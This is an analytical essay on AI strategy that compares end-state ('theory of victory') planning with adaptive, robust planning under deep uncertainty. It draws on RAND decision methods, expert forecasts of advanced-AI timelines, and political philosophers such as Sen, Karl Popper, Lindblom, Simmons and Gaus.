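# Planning for advanced AI under deep uncertainty: adaptive methods compared with fixing an end state first

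## Planning back from a goal and planning forward from the present

Strategists use "advanced AI" to mean AI systems that match or exceed the best human experts at most intellectual work, including scientific research, engineering and running organisations. Such systems could speed up science and make countries much richer. They could also escape human control or help a small group seize power. AI strategy is the study of what governments, AI companies and others should do about these prospects, and most of it concerns four questions. How fast should developers go, and should anyone make them slow down? Should states bind one another by agreement, and how would they check compliance? What must a developer demonstrate about safety before it releases a system? Does the power these systems confer end up with one company, one government, an international body or a great many people?

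In end-state planning, a planner first chooses the end state, which is the condition of the world that the plan aims to bring about, and then derives today's actions from it. In adaptive planning, the planner chooses first actions together with rules for changing them as events unfold.

### The case for a fixed endpoint

AI strategists who plan from the end often speak of a "theory of victory", meaning a desired end state plus an account of how a strategy would bring it about. The phrase comes from military thought. War on the Rocks' *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory* uses it for a "continuous thread" of causal links between ends, ways and means that explains how an enemy comes to prefer giving in to fighting on. In Modern War Institute's *Channeling the Legacy of Kennan*, the closely related "theory of success" holds that action X will produce reaction Y because of reason Z, and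 that this will move conditions toward the end state. Its example is an American carrier group that sails through the Taiwan Strait after Chinese aircraft have entered Taiwan's air defence zone, on the theory that Beijing will take the passage as proof of American resolve. Once the theory is written down, anyone can see where it might fail, for example if Beijing took the passage as a provocation instead.

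For AI, many strategists want the end state to be existential security, a lasting state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin is negligible. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition appears in *What is existential security*, describes it as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". The second half of that phrase matters because small risks accumulate. If the yearly risk is r and never changes, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. A risk of one in a thousand per year sounds tolerable, yet it leaves about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and less than one in twenty thousand of surviving ten thousand. Ord does not require zero risk. It is enough for the yearly risk to keep trending downwards, or to be extremely low and roughly stable. If the same one-in-a-thousand risk halved every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be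 about 82 percent. (The decline does have to be quick enough, since a risk that shrinks too slowly still adds up without limit.)

Existential security is more a standard than a description of a particular world. Strategists have proposed several ways to meet it, including a lasting ban on the most powerful systems, a single well-controlled AI that enforces the rules, and a permanent technological advantage for defenders.

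The plainest reason to settle on an end state early is clarity. People who know what they want to build can ask what it requires, but people who know only what they want to avoid have no obvious way to rank their efforts. *Why Policymakers Are Confused About Victory*, in The Fletcher Forum, gives the example of Afghanistan, where scholars and policymakers seemed unsure what victory over the Taliban would mean once nation-building was part of the project. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, a chapter written for the American research organisation RAND, observes that the United States has lost few battles in more than half a century but has seldom achieved the political outcomes it stated at the start of its wars. In Iraq, it won the military contest easily but had not thought hard enough about what came next. This is decent evidence that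 planners should think past the first success, but weaker evidence for a detailed end state, because a government can state its political aim clearly and still not know how to reach it.

Planning back from a goal can also help organisations coordinate. Suppose one organisation campaigns for a worldwide halt to AI development, while another helps its own country's leading company get far enough ahead to impose safety rules on everybody else. Both want to prevent catastrophe, but each makes the other's plan harder. If neither states its intended end state, they may mistake each other for allies. Stating it will not end the disagreement, but it lets them debate which end state to pursue, or divide the work.

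An end state also gives planners a test for interim steps. For example, a rule that denies a rival country advanced computer chips slows a competitor, which may look like progress if planners consider only the rule's immediate effect. If the end state depends on a treaty with that rival, they also have to count the damage to the negotiations. Planners without an end state would have no particular reason to look for that damage.

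Not all military strategists would start with the goal. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that beginning with goals or interests is "mostly" futile, because goals unconnected to real-world challenges are usually vague, impractical and highly subjective. It recommends beginning with a theory of the challenge, then adding a theory of success and a theory of failure. Choosing a goal also need not mean choosing how to reach it. *Theories of Victory* (Lee, 2005), a lecture in the US Naval War College's archives, compares a theory of victory to a roadmap with many possible routes.

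### Deep uncertainty and the two orders of analysis

The harder objection to end-state planning concerns knowledge. To work backwards from a distant goal, planners need to know roughly how the world gets from here to there, and sometimes they don't. In RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the uncertainty counts as deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

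- which models describe how the main forces in a system relate to one another;
- what probabilities to give the key variables;
- how to weigh and value the possible outcomes.

A car insurer faces plenty of uncertainty, but none of it is deep, because the insurer understands how accidents happen, has long records of how often they do, and can measure losses in money, which everybody counts the same way. Popper uses foreign policy to illustrate deep uncertainty. Two former American ambassadors to the United Nations, John Bolton and Samantha Power, could read the same evidence and draw opposite policy conclusions, partly because they hold different beliefs about what causes what. The definition covers disagreement as well as ignorance, so even if each ambassador feels certain, the uncertainty is deep for anyone who needs both of them to support a decision.

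Conventional analysis starts with a forecast of future conditions. Analysts find the action that does best under those conditions, then check how sensitive that choice is to the forecast. Popper calls this approach "agree on assumptions", because the parties have to agree on what the future holds before they can decide what to do. RAND researchers also call it "predict-then-act". Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) grant in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that it works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, they expect the parties either to argue about projections and never get to solutions, or to settle on a projection and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

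The alternative, "agree on decisions", starts from the options. Analysts take the plans people are considering, stress-test each one against a wide range of assumptions to find the conditions under which it fails, and try to fix its weak points. The parties then compare the revised plans and choose. The main question is what someone would have to believe to prefer plan A to plan B, rather than what will happen. People with very different expectations can often agree on the answer, and sometimes they find that their disagreement about the future doesn't affect the choice.

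An American dispute over insurance shows how much the order can matter. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers dropped terrorism cover for commercial buildings. In 2002 Congress responded with a federal guarantee against very large losses, on condition that insurers offer cover against attacks of every size. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, legislators wanted to know whether it saved or cost taxpayers money. The answer depended on how generously a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners after a large attack, which nobody could forecast. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury needed a single assumption for their forecasts, so they assumed no compensation and concluded that the law would be expensive.

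Lempert and colleagues varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover from 0 to 100 percent, and ran their model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. Whether the law saved money depended most on that share and on the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion. At almost any share above zero, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion. A legislator could therefore decide without a firm view on the odds of terrorism, by asking whether Congress would really leave uninsured owners without compensation. Congress renewed the law. Lempert and colleagues say their analysis contributed significantly to that debate, but this is their own assessment, and nobody knows how the vote would have gone without it.

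### Robust strategies, signposts and triggers

A small example makes the vocabulary of adaptive planning easier to learn. A couple planning a summer wedding in a rainy country must book months ahead, too early for a useful forecast. They can book a garden, book a hall, or book the garden and pay a hire firm to keep a tent in reserve. They score each plan out of ten for a dry day and for a wet one.

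| Plan | Dry day | Wet day | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Hall | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Garden, tent in reserve | 9 | 7 | 1 |

Regret is how far a strategy falls short of the best available strategy in a given future. On a wet day, the best choice is the hall, which scores 8. The bare garden scores 2, so its regret is 6. The bare garden is a bold bet, a commitment that does very well in some futures and poorly in the others. The reserved tent is never the best choice, but its regret is never more than one point. That makes it a robust strategy, one that performs well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of plausible futures. Popper gives an example with four courses of action, in which a hybrid comes second in almost every future. An analyst who looked for the best plan under one forecast would probably have rejected the hybrid.

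The tent plan also needs a rule for when to put the tent up. The couple's signpost, a trend or event that people watch for evidence that a plan needs changing, is the weather forecast. They agree to call the hire firm if Wednesday's forecast gives Saturday a 40 percent chance of rain. That value is the trigger, the point at which a planned change falls due. The lead time, from the signal until the response takes effect, is the three days the firm needs. Friday's forecast would be more accurate, but it would come too late for the firm to supply the tent by Saturday. The plan also depends on the firm having a tent free that weekend, which is a load-bearing assumption, one that would make the plan fail if it were false.

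Popper distinguishes an adaptive plan, such as the tent, from a Plan B that people improvise when things go wrong. The makers of an adaptive plan decide beforehand which signals to watch and which course to switch to. Lempert and colleagues worked on adaptive plans with a Californian water supplier, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency. Every five years the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap had grown past a preset threshold. Lempert and colleagues report that the agency won support for its plan even from customers who were dubious about climate change. Those customers had to accept only a rule about what to do if water ran short, not a climate forecast.

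### Adaptive planners set goals too

Adaptive planning also involves goals and is not merely reactive. Planners can't calculate regret until someone decides what to measure, and the scores in the wedding table depend on that decision. If one partner cares about sunlight and the other about keeping elderly relatives comfortable, they will fill in different numbers, and the robust plan may change.

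The main adaptive methods start with explicit goals. The adaptive pathways method, which Dutch water planners helped to develop, begins by defining success in terms of indicators and targets. For a shipping river, the target could be that the channel is too shallow for boats on no more than about seven days a year. Lempert and colleagues likewise start by having the parties define their goals, along with their options and uncertainties. Popper opens a chapter on planning under deep uncertainty by identifying end goals, and later writes, "No serious discussion of strategy can occur without specifying the end objectives". Popper also recommends that a divided group imagine itself in a desirable future, describe that future in some detail and look back from it to find paths from the present. This is a form of backcasting, which is very close to end-state planning, and it comes at the start of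 an adaptive process.

Another reason adaptive planners need a goal is that regret only measures how an option compares with the other available options. As Popper notes, a strategy with no regret may still lead somewhere bad. When every option is dreadful, the least dreadful one has zero regret. Planners who don't compare the result with what they originally wanted will not notice that they need better options, which is a serious problem if the danger is human extinction.

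End-state planners can also allow for more than one route. Lee's roadmap has many, and a planner can write a theory of victory as a set of conditionals, with one route if states cooperate and another if they do not. So the useful disagreement is about how specific the goal should be, how early planners should fix it, and on what grounds they may revise it.

Much of the appeal of a fixed endpoint comes from its detail, but so does much of its exposure to error. Hardly anyone objects to the goal "the risk of extinction stays negligible", but it rules out so little that it barely works as a test of interim steps. The goal "an international agency controls every large computing cluster" gives a sharp test, but it relies on a guess that such an agency is feasible and would be safe, and that controlling large clusters would be enough.

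Timing involves a similar trade-off. Planners who wait will know more when they choose, but other people will keep acting in the meantime, and some of their actions may rule out end states that nobody has considered yet.

An end-state planner who gets bad news normally looks for another way to reach the same goal. Lempert and colleagues expect the parties to revisit their objectives as well, once they have seen how the plans perform. A goal should be stable enough for allies to coordinate around it despite surprises, but still open to change if evidence undermines the reasons for choosing it. The practical difficulty is saying in advance what would be a good enough reason to change it.

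This section first reviews the evidence on these questions from expert surveys, philosophical argument, decision theory and formal models, then from computer experiments, field cases, company studies and military practice. It ends with AI workshops, published AI strategies and the conduct of AI companies and governments, because these are most closely related to the decisions at issue.

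## How uncertain the strategic questions about advanced AI are

Planners have little need for adaptive methods when they can forecast well, but they will struggle to work backward from a goal if they can barely forecast at all. Even forecasts about AI that turn out wrong can therefore help planners choose a method, because the size of the errors and disagreements indicates how much anyone knows.

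### Two scales of uncertainty

Hugh Courtney, Jane Kirkland and Patrick Viguerie, consultants at McKinsey, proposed a four-level scale of uncertainty for businesses in *Strategy Under Uncertainty* (1997). It measures what remains unknown after a company has done the best analysis it can. At level 1, the future is clear enough for a single forecast. At level 2, one of a few distinct outcomes will occur, as when a legislature either passes a deregulation bill or rejects it. At level 3, the outcome could fall anywhere within a range, as with the share of households in a new market that will buy a product. At level 4, so many unknowns interact that nobody can identify even the range of possible outcomes, as for a Western company considering a major investment in Russia in 1992. Courtney and his colleagues thought level 4 cases were rare and expected most of them to move to a lower level over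 time.

A company can respond with one of three postures. It can try to shape its industry, adapt to whatever the industry becomes, or "reserve the right to play", which means investing just enough to be able to commit later. Courtney and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of move. Big bets are much the same as the bold bets described earlier. Options, such as a small trial before a full launch, keep the large gain within reach while limiting the loss. No-regret moves pay off whatever happens. (This isn't quite regret in the sense of the wedding table. A move that earns a little in every future counts as no-regret here, even if some other strategy would have earned far more.)

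*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty: From Theory to Practice* (2019), a handbook Popper edited with Vincent Marchau, Warren Walker and Pieter Bloemen, uses a finer scale. It grades uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance, separately for each of four things a planner might not know.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4a | Level 4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside conditions | One clear future | Several futures with probabilities | A few plausible futures | Many plausible futures | Unknown |
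| How the system works | One deterministic model | One probabilistic model | A few rival models | Many rival models | Unknown |
| Outcomes | Point estimate | Estimate with a confidence interval | Limited range | Wide range | Unknown |
| How to value outcomes | One set of weights | Several sets with probabilities | Limited range of weights | Wide range of weights | Unknown |

Deep uncertainty begins at level 4. The separate rows are useful for AI because the same question can be at level 2 in one row and level 4 in another.

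### Forecasts of human-level AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AI will match people across most economically valuable work. The report is a synthesis rather than new research, and language models drafted most of its text under the researchers' direction. Its best-known numbers come from surveys of AI researchers. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for "full automation of labour" moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts on the public platform Metaculus, which uses a definition that is easier to meet, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

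All of these shifts are towards earlier dates, which is some evidence that the previous estimates were too late. But an estimate that can move 48 years in one year can't have been very firm.

The wording of the questions gives more reason for doubt. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the surveys, defines high-level machine intelligence as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation as existing when machines "could be built" to do the same for any occupation. Since occupations are made of tasks, the two dates should be close together, yet the medians are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make a later date reasonable, but neither definition requires anyone to deploy the machines. They also note that even under one definition,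 a change of framing can move the answer by ten to 15 years.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools experts' answers to two questions, one about automating all tasks and one about automating all occupations. In the pooled results, the median expert gives a 20 percent chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts' estimates for 2048 range from 1 to 60 percent.

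The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, since corrected, presented 23 percent as another expert panel's probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would later say that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. A respondent could be certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect 23 percent of the panel to disagree.

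Forecasters would normally correct such problems by comparing old predictions with what happened. If it rains on seven in ten of the days when a weather forecaster says "70 percent", people can trust that forecaster's next "70 percent". Sarma and colleagues point out that there is no comparable set of forecasts with known outcomes for human-level AI. They also cite an older analysis, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to predict that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked.

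### Where events have overtaken the RAND report

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Sarma and colleagues call the most recent survey. The RAND report covers AI capabilities up to February 2026, more than two years later. Its latest figures include an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

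To illustrate disagreement, Sarma and colleagues used the chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of one expert panel put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solved one of these problems, about the equations of fluid flow. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher expected a result of that kind around 2054.

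Todd scored many shorter-term forecasts and found most of them too slow. He had predicted that AI systems would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. They reached 94 percent by September 2026. The field therefore now has some resolved forecasts, although none of them concerns human-level AI. Many forecasters also made the same mistake of doubting that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so their errors are closer to one observation than to many independent ones.

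The largest recent revision came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

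Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's study of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that scores on an internal index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate an AI-driven pace of about 1.7 times the historical rate.

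This surprised them. Even the most aggressive of their forecasts from three months earlier put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in that August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that better models and evidence made them "somewhat more confident".

Their dates had also moved both earlier and later. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the median date of its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 in late 2022. By the end of 2025 it had moved later, to late 2029 for fully automated coding, before AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that back to mid-2028. These dates refer to different milestones, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, a ten-year plan built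 around any of them would have had to be redone several times. To its credit, the group publishes its revisions and says where its model failed.

### Placing the questions

Next year's spending on computing is close to level 1. Companies order chips and start building data centres well before they need them, so they have already committed much of the money. Sarma and colleagues count computing trends and capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value. Planners can use a central estimate, but they should allow a generous margin. Todd reports that superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.

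The date when AI can replace top AI researchers belongs at level 3 on the business scale, because people can name a range of dates but can't agree on how to spread probability across it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance that this happens in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models but not in the computing used for experiments, and that faster growth in the latter could explain much of the acceleration. He also doubts the reported gains in productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their speed-up as high as 12 times, while he calculates that answers from OpenAI researchers imply about 1.3 times. The figures come from different companies and questions, but they show how hard it is to measure even AI's current effect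 on research.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median expert date of 2050 for the broader milestone of artificial general intelligence. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such AI exists, a later and vaguer event than the automation of AI research. On the handbook's scale, disagreement this wide puts the date between levels 3 and 4a.

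How fast progress would go after that is a level 4a question, because the parties use different models of what drives it. Lifland and colleagues assume that getting from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything takes more AI research, which the new researcher would do quickly. Tadepalli replies that this step may depend on data from fields outside AI, which even brilliant automated researchers would have to wait for. METR's study measured progress towards automating AI research, so it can't settle this disagreement.

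Nobody can say with much confidence how hard alignment is, meaning making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Researchers can test current systems, but they disagree about whether the results will carry over to systems much more capable than the testers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Sarma and colleagues describe, domain experts and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured argument. The uncertainty about alignment is at least level 4a, and part of it is probably 4b, since alignment may fail in ways no researcher has thought of.

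The question of what a good end state would be fits the bottom row of the handbook's table. It does not fit naturally on the business scale, because Courtney and colleagues could assume that a company wants to make money. People differ over how much freedom to give up for safety, how widely to share power, and how much risk the living may run on behalf of later generations. Research can inform these choices, but even with a perfect forecast, people would still give these concerns different weights.

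### Would an agreed date make the uncertainty ordinary?

Someone could accept all this but argue that the uncertainty is temporary, because planners will have the firm prediction that conventional analysis needs if forecasts converge on 2027 or 2028.

An agreed date for the arrival of advanced AI would help planners. If it were due in one year, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate couldn't be the main protection, so they could look first for measures with shorter lead times. But the date belongs to the top row of the handbook's table, and the uncertainty in the other three rows could remain unchanged.

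There is already some evidence that AI's capabilities can advance faster than its economic effects. Todd finds that most forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected no large effects on national income or employment by now. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* asked experts to suppose that progress is rapid, and the median expert still gave only a one-in-ten chance that growth in advanced economies would reach 10 percent a year in 2050. Some respondents feared that AI would close off poorer countries' usual route to development, which might greatly change who benefits from growth.

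Disagreements about values would remain too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is well short of a consensus, and some of the split may come from different estimates of the danger. Agreeing on the date wouldn't remove the split. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their date that companies should pause and governments should then negotiate an international agreement. An official who accepted the same date but feared a rival country more than a loss of control could conclude that their own country should hurry.

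The date also depends on what people do about it. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, yet one of the decisions it is meant to inform is whether to slow down. Mowshowitz, who takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 seriously, says a plan should not rely on having more time than that. He also rejects any plan with no fallback if the crucial events come later.

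### Several levels in one strategy

A government that wants to prevent a catastrophe from automated AI research can use a forecast to set next year's computing budget for its testing institute. Because the date of automation is so uncertain, the government can also prepare measures that lose little value if automation comes later than expected, such as draft emergency rules and standing contracts with outside inspectors.

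Better protection of AI models against theft is close to a no-regret move because it is useful on both short and long timelines, although the extra security may slow research. A crash programme to build superhuman AI before any rival would be a big bet. It might succeed if alignment is easy and an early lead is decisive, but it could be ruinous if alignment is hard. There is no agreed probability for either condition, so a calculation that assumes these probabilities would hide the main dispute.

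Courtney and colleagues' categories need care when applied to governments. A company that loses a big bet mostly loses its investors' money, but a government's failed bet on advanced AI may harm people who never agreed to it. A company that reserves the right to play can also decide never to enter the market, while a government can't keep its citizens out of a world with advanced AI.

The levels within the strategy also affect one another. The easy forecast of computing spending assumes that companies keep building at their planned pace. If the government decides alignment is too uncertain and secures an international pause, that forecast will be wrong, and the testing institute may need fewer chips and more inspectors.

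## Philosophical arguments over whether the next step needs an ideal endpoint

Deep uncertainty makes a distant goal hard to specify, but planners may need at least a rough one to tell good steps from bad. Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a goal is needed, in their case a perfectly just society. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms of the modern debate, worked out the principles of such a society first because he thought nothing else could give a systematic grasp of the injustices people actually face.

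### Sen's mountains

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected that order of work in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes his central claim that, for choosing policies or institutions, "the identification of fully just social arrangements is neither necessary nor sufficient".

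Sen argues that an ideal endpoint isn't necessary because people can compare two options directly. A surveyor can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley by measuring both, without considering Everest. Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, describes another of Sen's comparisons: people can judge a particular Picasso worse than a particular Van Gogh without any idea of the perfect picture. Sen's argument doesn't require a complete ranking either. People can agree that ending a famine would make a country more just while still disagreeing about its inheritance tax.

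Knowing the ideal isn't sufficient either. Knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain doesn't help a surveyor work out which of two other mountains is taller. Knowing the best option would help rank the others if options got better as they came to resemble it, but often they don't. Sen imagines a person who likes red wine best, then white, and dislikes a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red than white is. Institutions can work the same way. A perfectly just society would have no use for courts that compensate victims of discrimination, but abolishing those courts in a real society would make it less just, even though it would then resemble the perfect one a little more.

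A review in La Vie des idées, a French online magazine, objects that the mountain comparison depends on height, a standard everyone accepts. People disagree about the standard for justice, which might be liberty, collective happiness or something else. This is a difficulty for Sen, who offers no single criterion. But it doesn't favour starting with the ideal, because people also need a standard to decide which society is ideal. If they call a society ideal because it has the least oppression, they can compare two imperfect societies by how much oppression each has, without referring to the ideal.

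In *Is it Ethical to Use a Single Probability Density Function?*, Lempert, Groves and Fischbach (2013) use Sen's framework to defend robust decision making, RAND's method of comparing options across many simulated futures. They argue that deep uncertainty and competing values make the usual quantitative tools hard to combine with ethical reasoning, and they illustrate their alternative with abrupt climate change and the management of the Colorado River. An analyst who can't rank policies until everyone accepts one set of probabilities is in much the same position as a philosopher who can't rank reforms until everyone accepts one picture of perfect justice. Both could start by comparing the options they have.

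Sen's argument supports only part of this defence. He shows that people who know enough about their options can rank them without an ideal. But the surveyor can measure both mountains, whereas a planner under deep uncertainty doesn't know how good either option is. Sen's argument also doesn't show that planners should prefer the option that holds up in the most futures.

### The older case for small steps

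Two earlier writers relied more on the limits of knowledge. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper (not the Popper who writes for RAND) attacked "utopian engineering", in which reformers draw up a blueprint for the whole society before they act. He recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which they look for and fight society's worst evils. He argued that people agree more easily on what is intolerable than on what would be perfect, and that they can learn from a small reform that fails, while a government that changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result.

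Karl Popper also pointed out that a blueprint takes so long to carry out that people may revise it before they finish. The steps they have already taken may then lead away from the new goal, and every later revision can cause the same problem.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar view from the work of government officials. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that for complicated problems, nobody can follow the textbook procedure of stating all their values, listing every option and choosing the best. Officials instead make "successive limited comparisons". They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, pick one, watch what happens and compare again. A series of these choices can settle into a consistent direction that nobody planned, which business scholars call emergent strategy.

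Lindblom argues that officials can agree on a policy without agreeing on a goal. His example is the extension of old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals supported it because they wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, while conservatives hoped it would lead unions to demand fewer private pensions. RAND researchers later called a very similar idea "agree on decisions".

Neither Lindblom nor Karl Popper proved that small steps add up to a large improvement. Lindblom admitted that officials may overlook excellent policies simply because no chain of small changes leads to them. Popper's argument assumes that a society survives its mistakes and can correct them. Adaptive planners don't have to prefer small steps. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, considers some kind of societal transformation inevitable, and recommends methods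 built around learning because experts and decision-makers are "sure to be surprised".

### Simmons and the route to the summit

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), the philosopher John Simmons uses Sen's mountain analogy to argue against him. A surveyor can compare two lesser peaks without knowing about Everest, but a climber who wants to reach the top of Everest needs to know where it is. Simmons argues that the relative height of two lesser peaks settles the choice between them only if both lie on equally feasible routes to the highest. In his sense, a reform that makes things worse for a while could be progress, but a reform that makes society more just this year is not progress if it puts perfect justice out of reach.

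The argument for an ideal endpoint is strongest when one reform affects the chances of the next. Suppose a country would be at its best with both open borders and generous welfare. If it opens its borders first, voters may turn against welfare spending and prevent the second reform. Someone who evaluates only the first reform will miss this effect.

Simmons's test requires an ideal society that people can reach. If they can't reach it, no lesser society is a step toward it, and the test can't rank anything. Followers of Rawls try to avoid this problem by counting only realistically achievable societies as ideals, but then they have to know what people could achieve several generations from now.

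The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, uses Lenin and his allies as an example of people who were certain of their ideal and wrong about it. They fought the gradual reforms that led to European social democracy because those reforms made life better, and satisfied workers might leave the wider system in place. Similar thinking prevailed in many countries, tens of millions of people died, and the socialist paradise never appeared. Simmons isn't committed to anything like this, since he allows only morally permissible steps. But he does permit some sacrifice for a distant goal that may turn out not to exist.

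### Gaus's rugged landscape

The philosopher Gerald Gaus thought both camps had found a real problem. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he treated possible societies as locations in a landscape, with similar societies close together and height standing for justice. The landscape's shape depends on how much institutions affect one another. Gaus borrowed a model from evolutionary biology in which N is the number of parts in a system, here institutions, and K is the number of other parts that influence each one. When K is zero, each institution contributes to justice independently of the others, and every uphill path leads to the same peak. When every institution influences every other, so that K = N − 1, a single change can move a society to almost any height, and there are many separate peaks.

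Gaus (2018) considers a society that makes four kinds of decision and can leave each to the market, to officials or to a democratic vote. That gives 3⁴ = 81 possible societies, and ten kinds of decision would give 59,049. The table shows five of the 81 as a democratic socialist might arrange and score them.

| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
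| One step away from the ideal | Officials | Market | Officials | Market | 60 |
| Today | Officials | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| One step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Two steps towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Officials | Market | Unknown |
| The ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Putting public goods to a vote lowers the score while the market still sets incomes, because wealthy people can dominate the vote. The ideal includes the same vote, but there voters also decide incomes. Someone who always takes the best available step will move to 60 and stay there, 40 points short of the ideal, because no nearby step is better. If the first step towards the ideal had scored 65, the same person would have taken it without knowing where the ideal was. Local improvement is bound to miss the ideal when every route there includes a step that lowers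 the score. It can also miss when some route improves at every step, if a larger immediate gain leads to a lower-scoring arrangement that no nearby step improves.

Gaus calls the decision between 60 and 40 "The Choice". *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes him describing one option as "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice". The ideal on the other side is much less certain, because people understand societies like their own far better than untried ones, so the figure of 100 is a guess. Gaus expects that anyone who reached the unscored society would drastically reassess what lies beyond it: "As we approach the ideal, it changes before our eyes".

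A few added assumptions let us estimate how confident the idealist would have to be. Suppose every step takes a decade, the society not yet given a score is also assigned 40, and planners add up the scores over a century. Moving to 60 and staying there gives 600 points. Pursuing the ideal gives 40 + 40 + (8 × 100) = 880 if it succeeds, but only 400 if the ideal proves unreachable and the society gets stuck at 40. Pursuing the ideal therefore has the higher expected total only if its chance of success is above about 42 percent. If the society can instead turn back after two decades and climb to 60, failure still yields 530 points, and the threshold falls to 20 percent. Even so, people who would live through the bad decades might reasonably demand better odds, since most of the gains would go to their grandchildren.

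Gaus argues that The Choice, between taking the best local step and moving towards the ideal, becomes almost certain to arise as institutions and the links between them multiply. His claim is about the landscape as a whole, and a particular reform can still do both. Either side therefore has to show that the two aims conflict in the case at hand.

### How often climbers get stuck

In *Pursuing social progress*, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) tried to quantify the trade-off with a computer model. They generated thousands of 33-by-33 grids in which each square was a possible society and neighbouring squares had similar values. Problem-solvers moved to the best of the eight squares around them and stopped when none was better. Ideal-seekers knew where the best square on the grid was, and moved to the best of the three neighbouring squares closest to it.

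On open terrain, every ideal-seeker reached the ideal, but only 35 percent of problem-solvers did. The average problem-solver finished at 73 percent of the ideal's value, which implies that those who got stuck averaged about 58 percent. The ideal-seekers went downhill on about 17 percent of their steps and spent 12 percent of the journey below their starting value. Averaged over the whole journey, the two groups did almost equally well, although this ignores how long a society might enjoy the ideal after reaching it.

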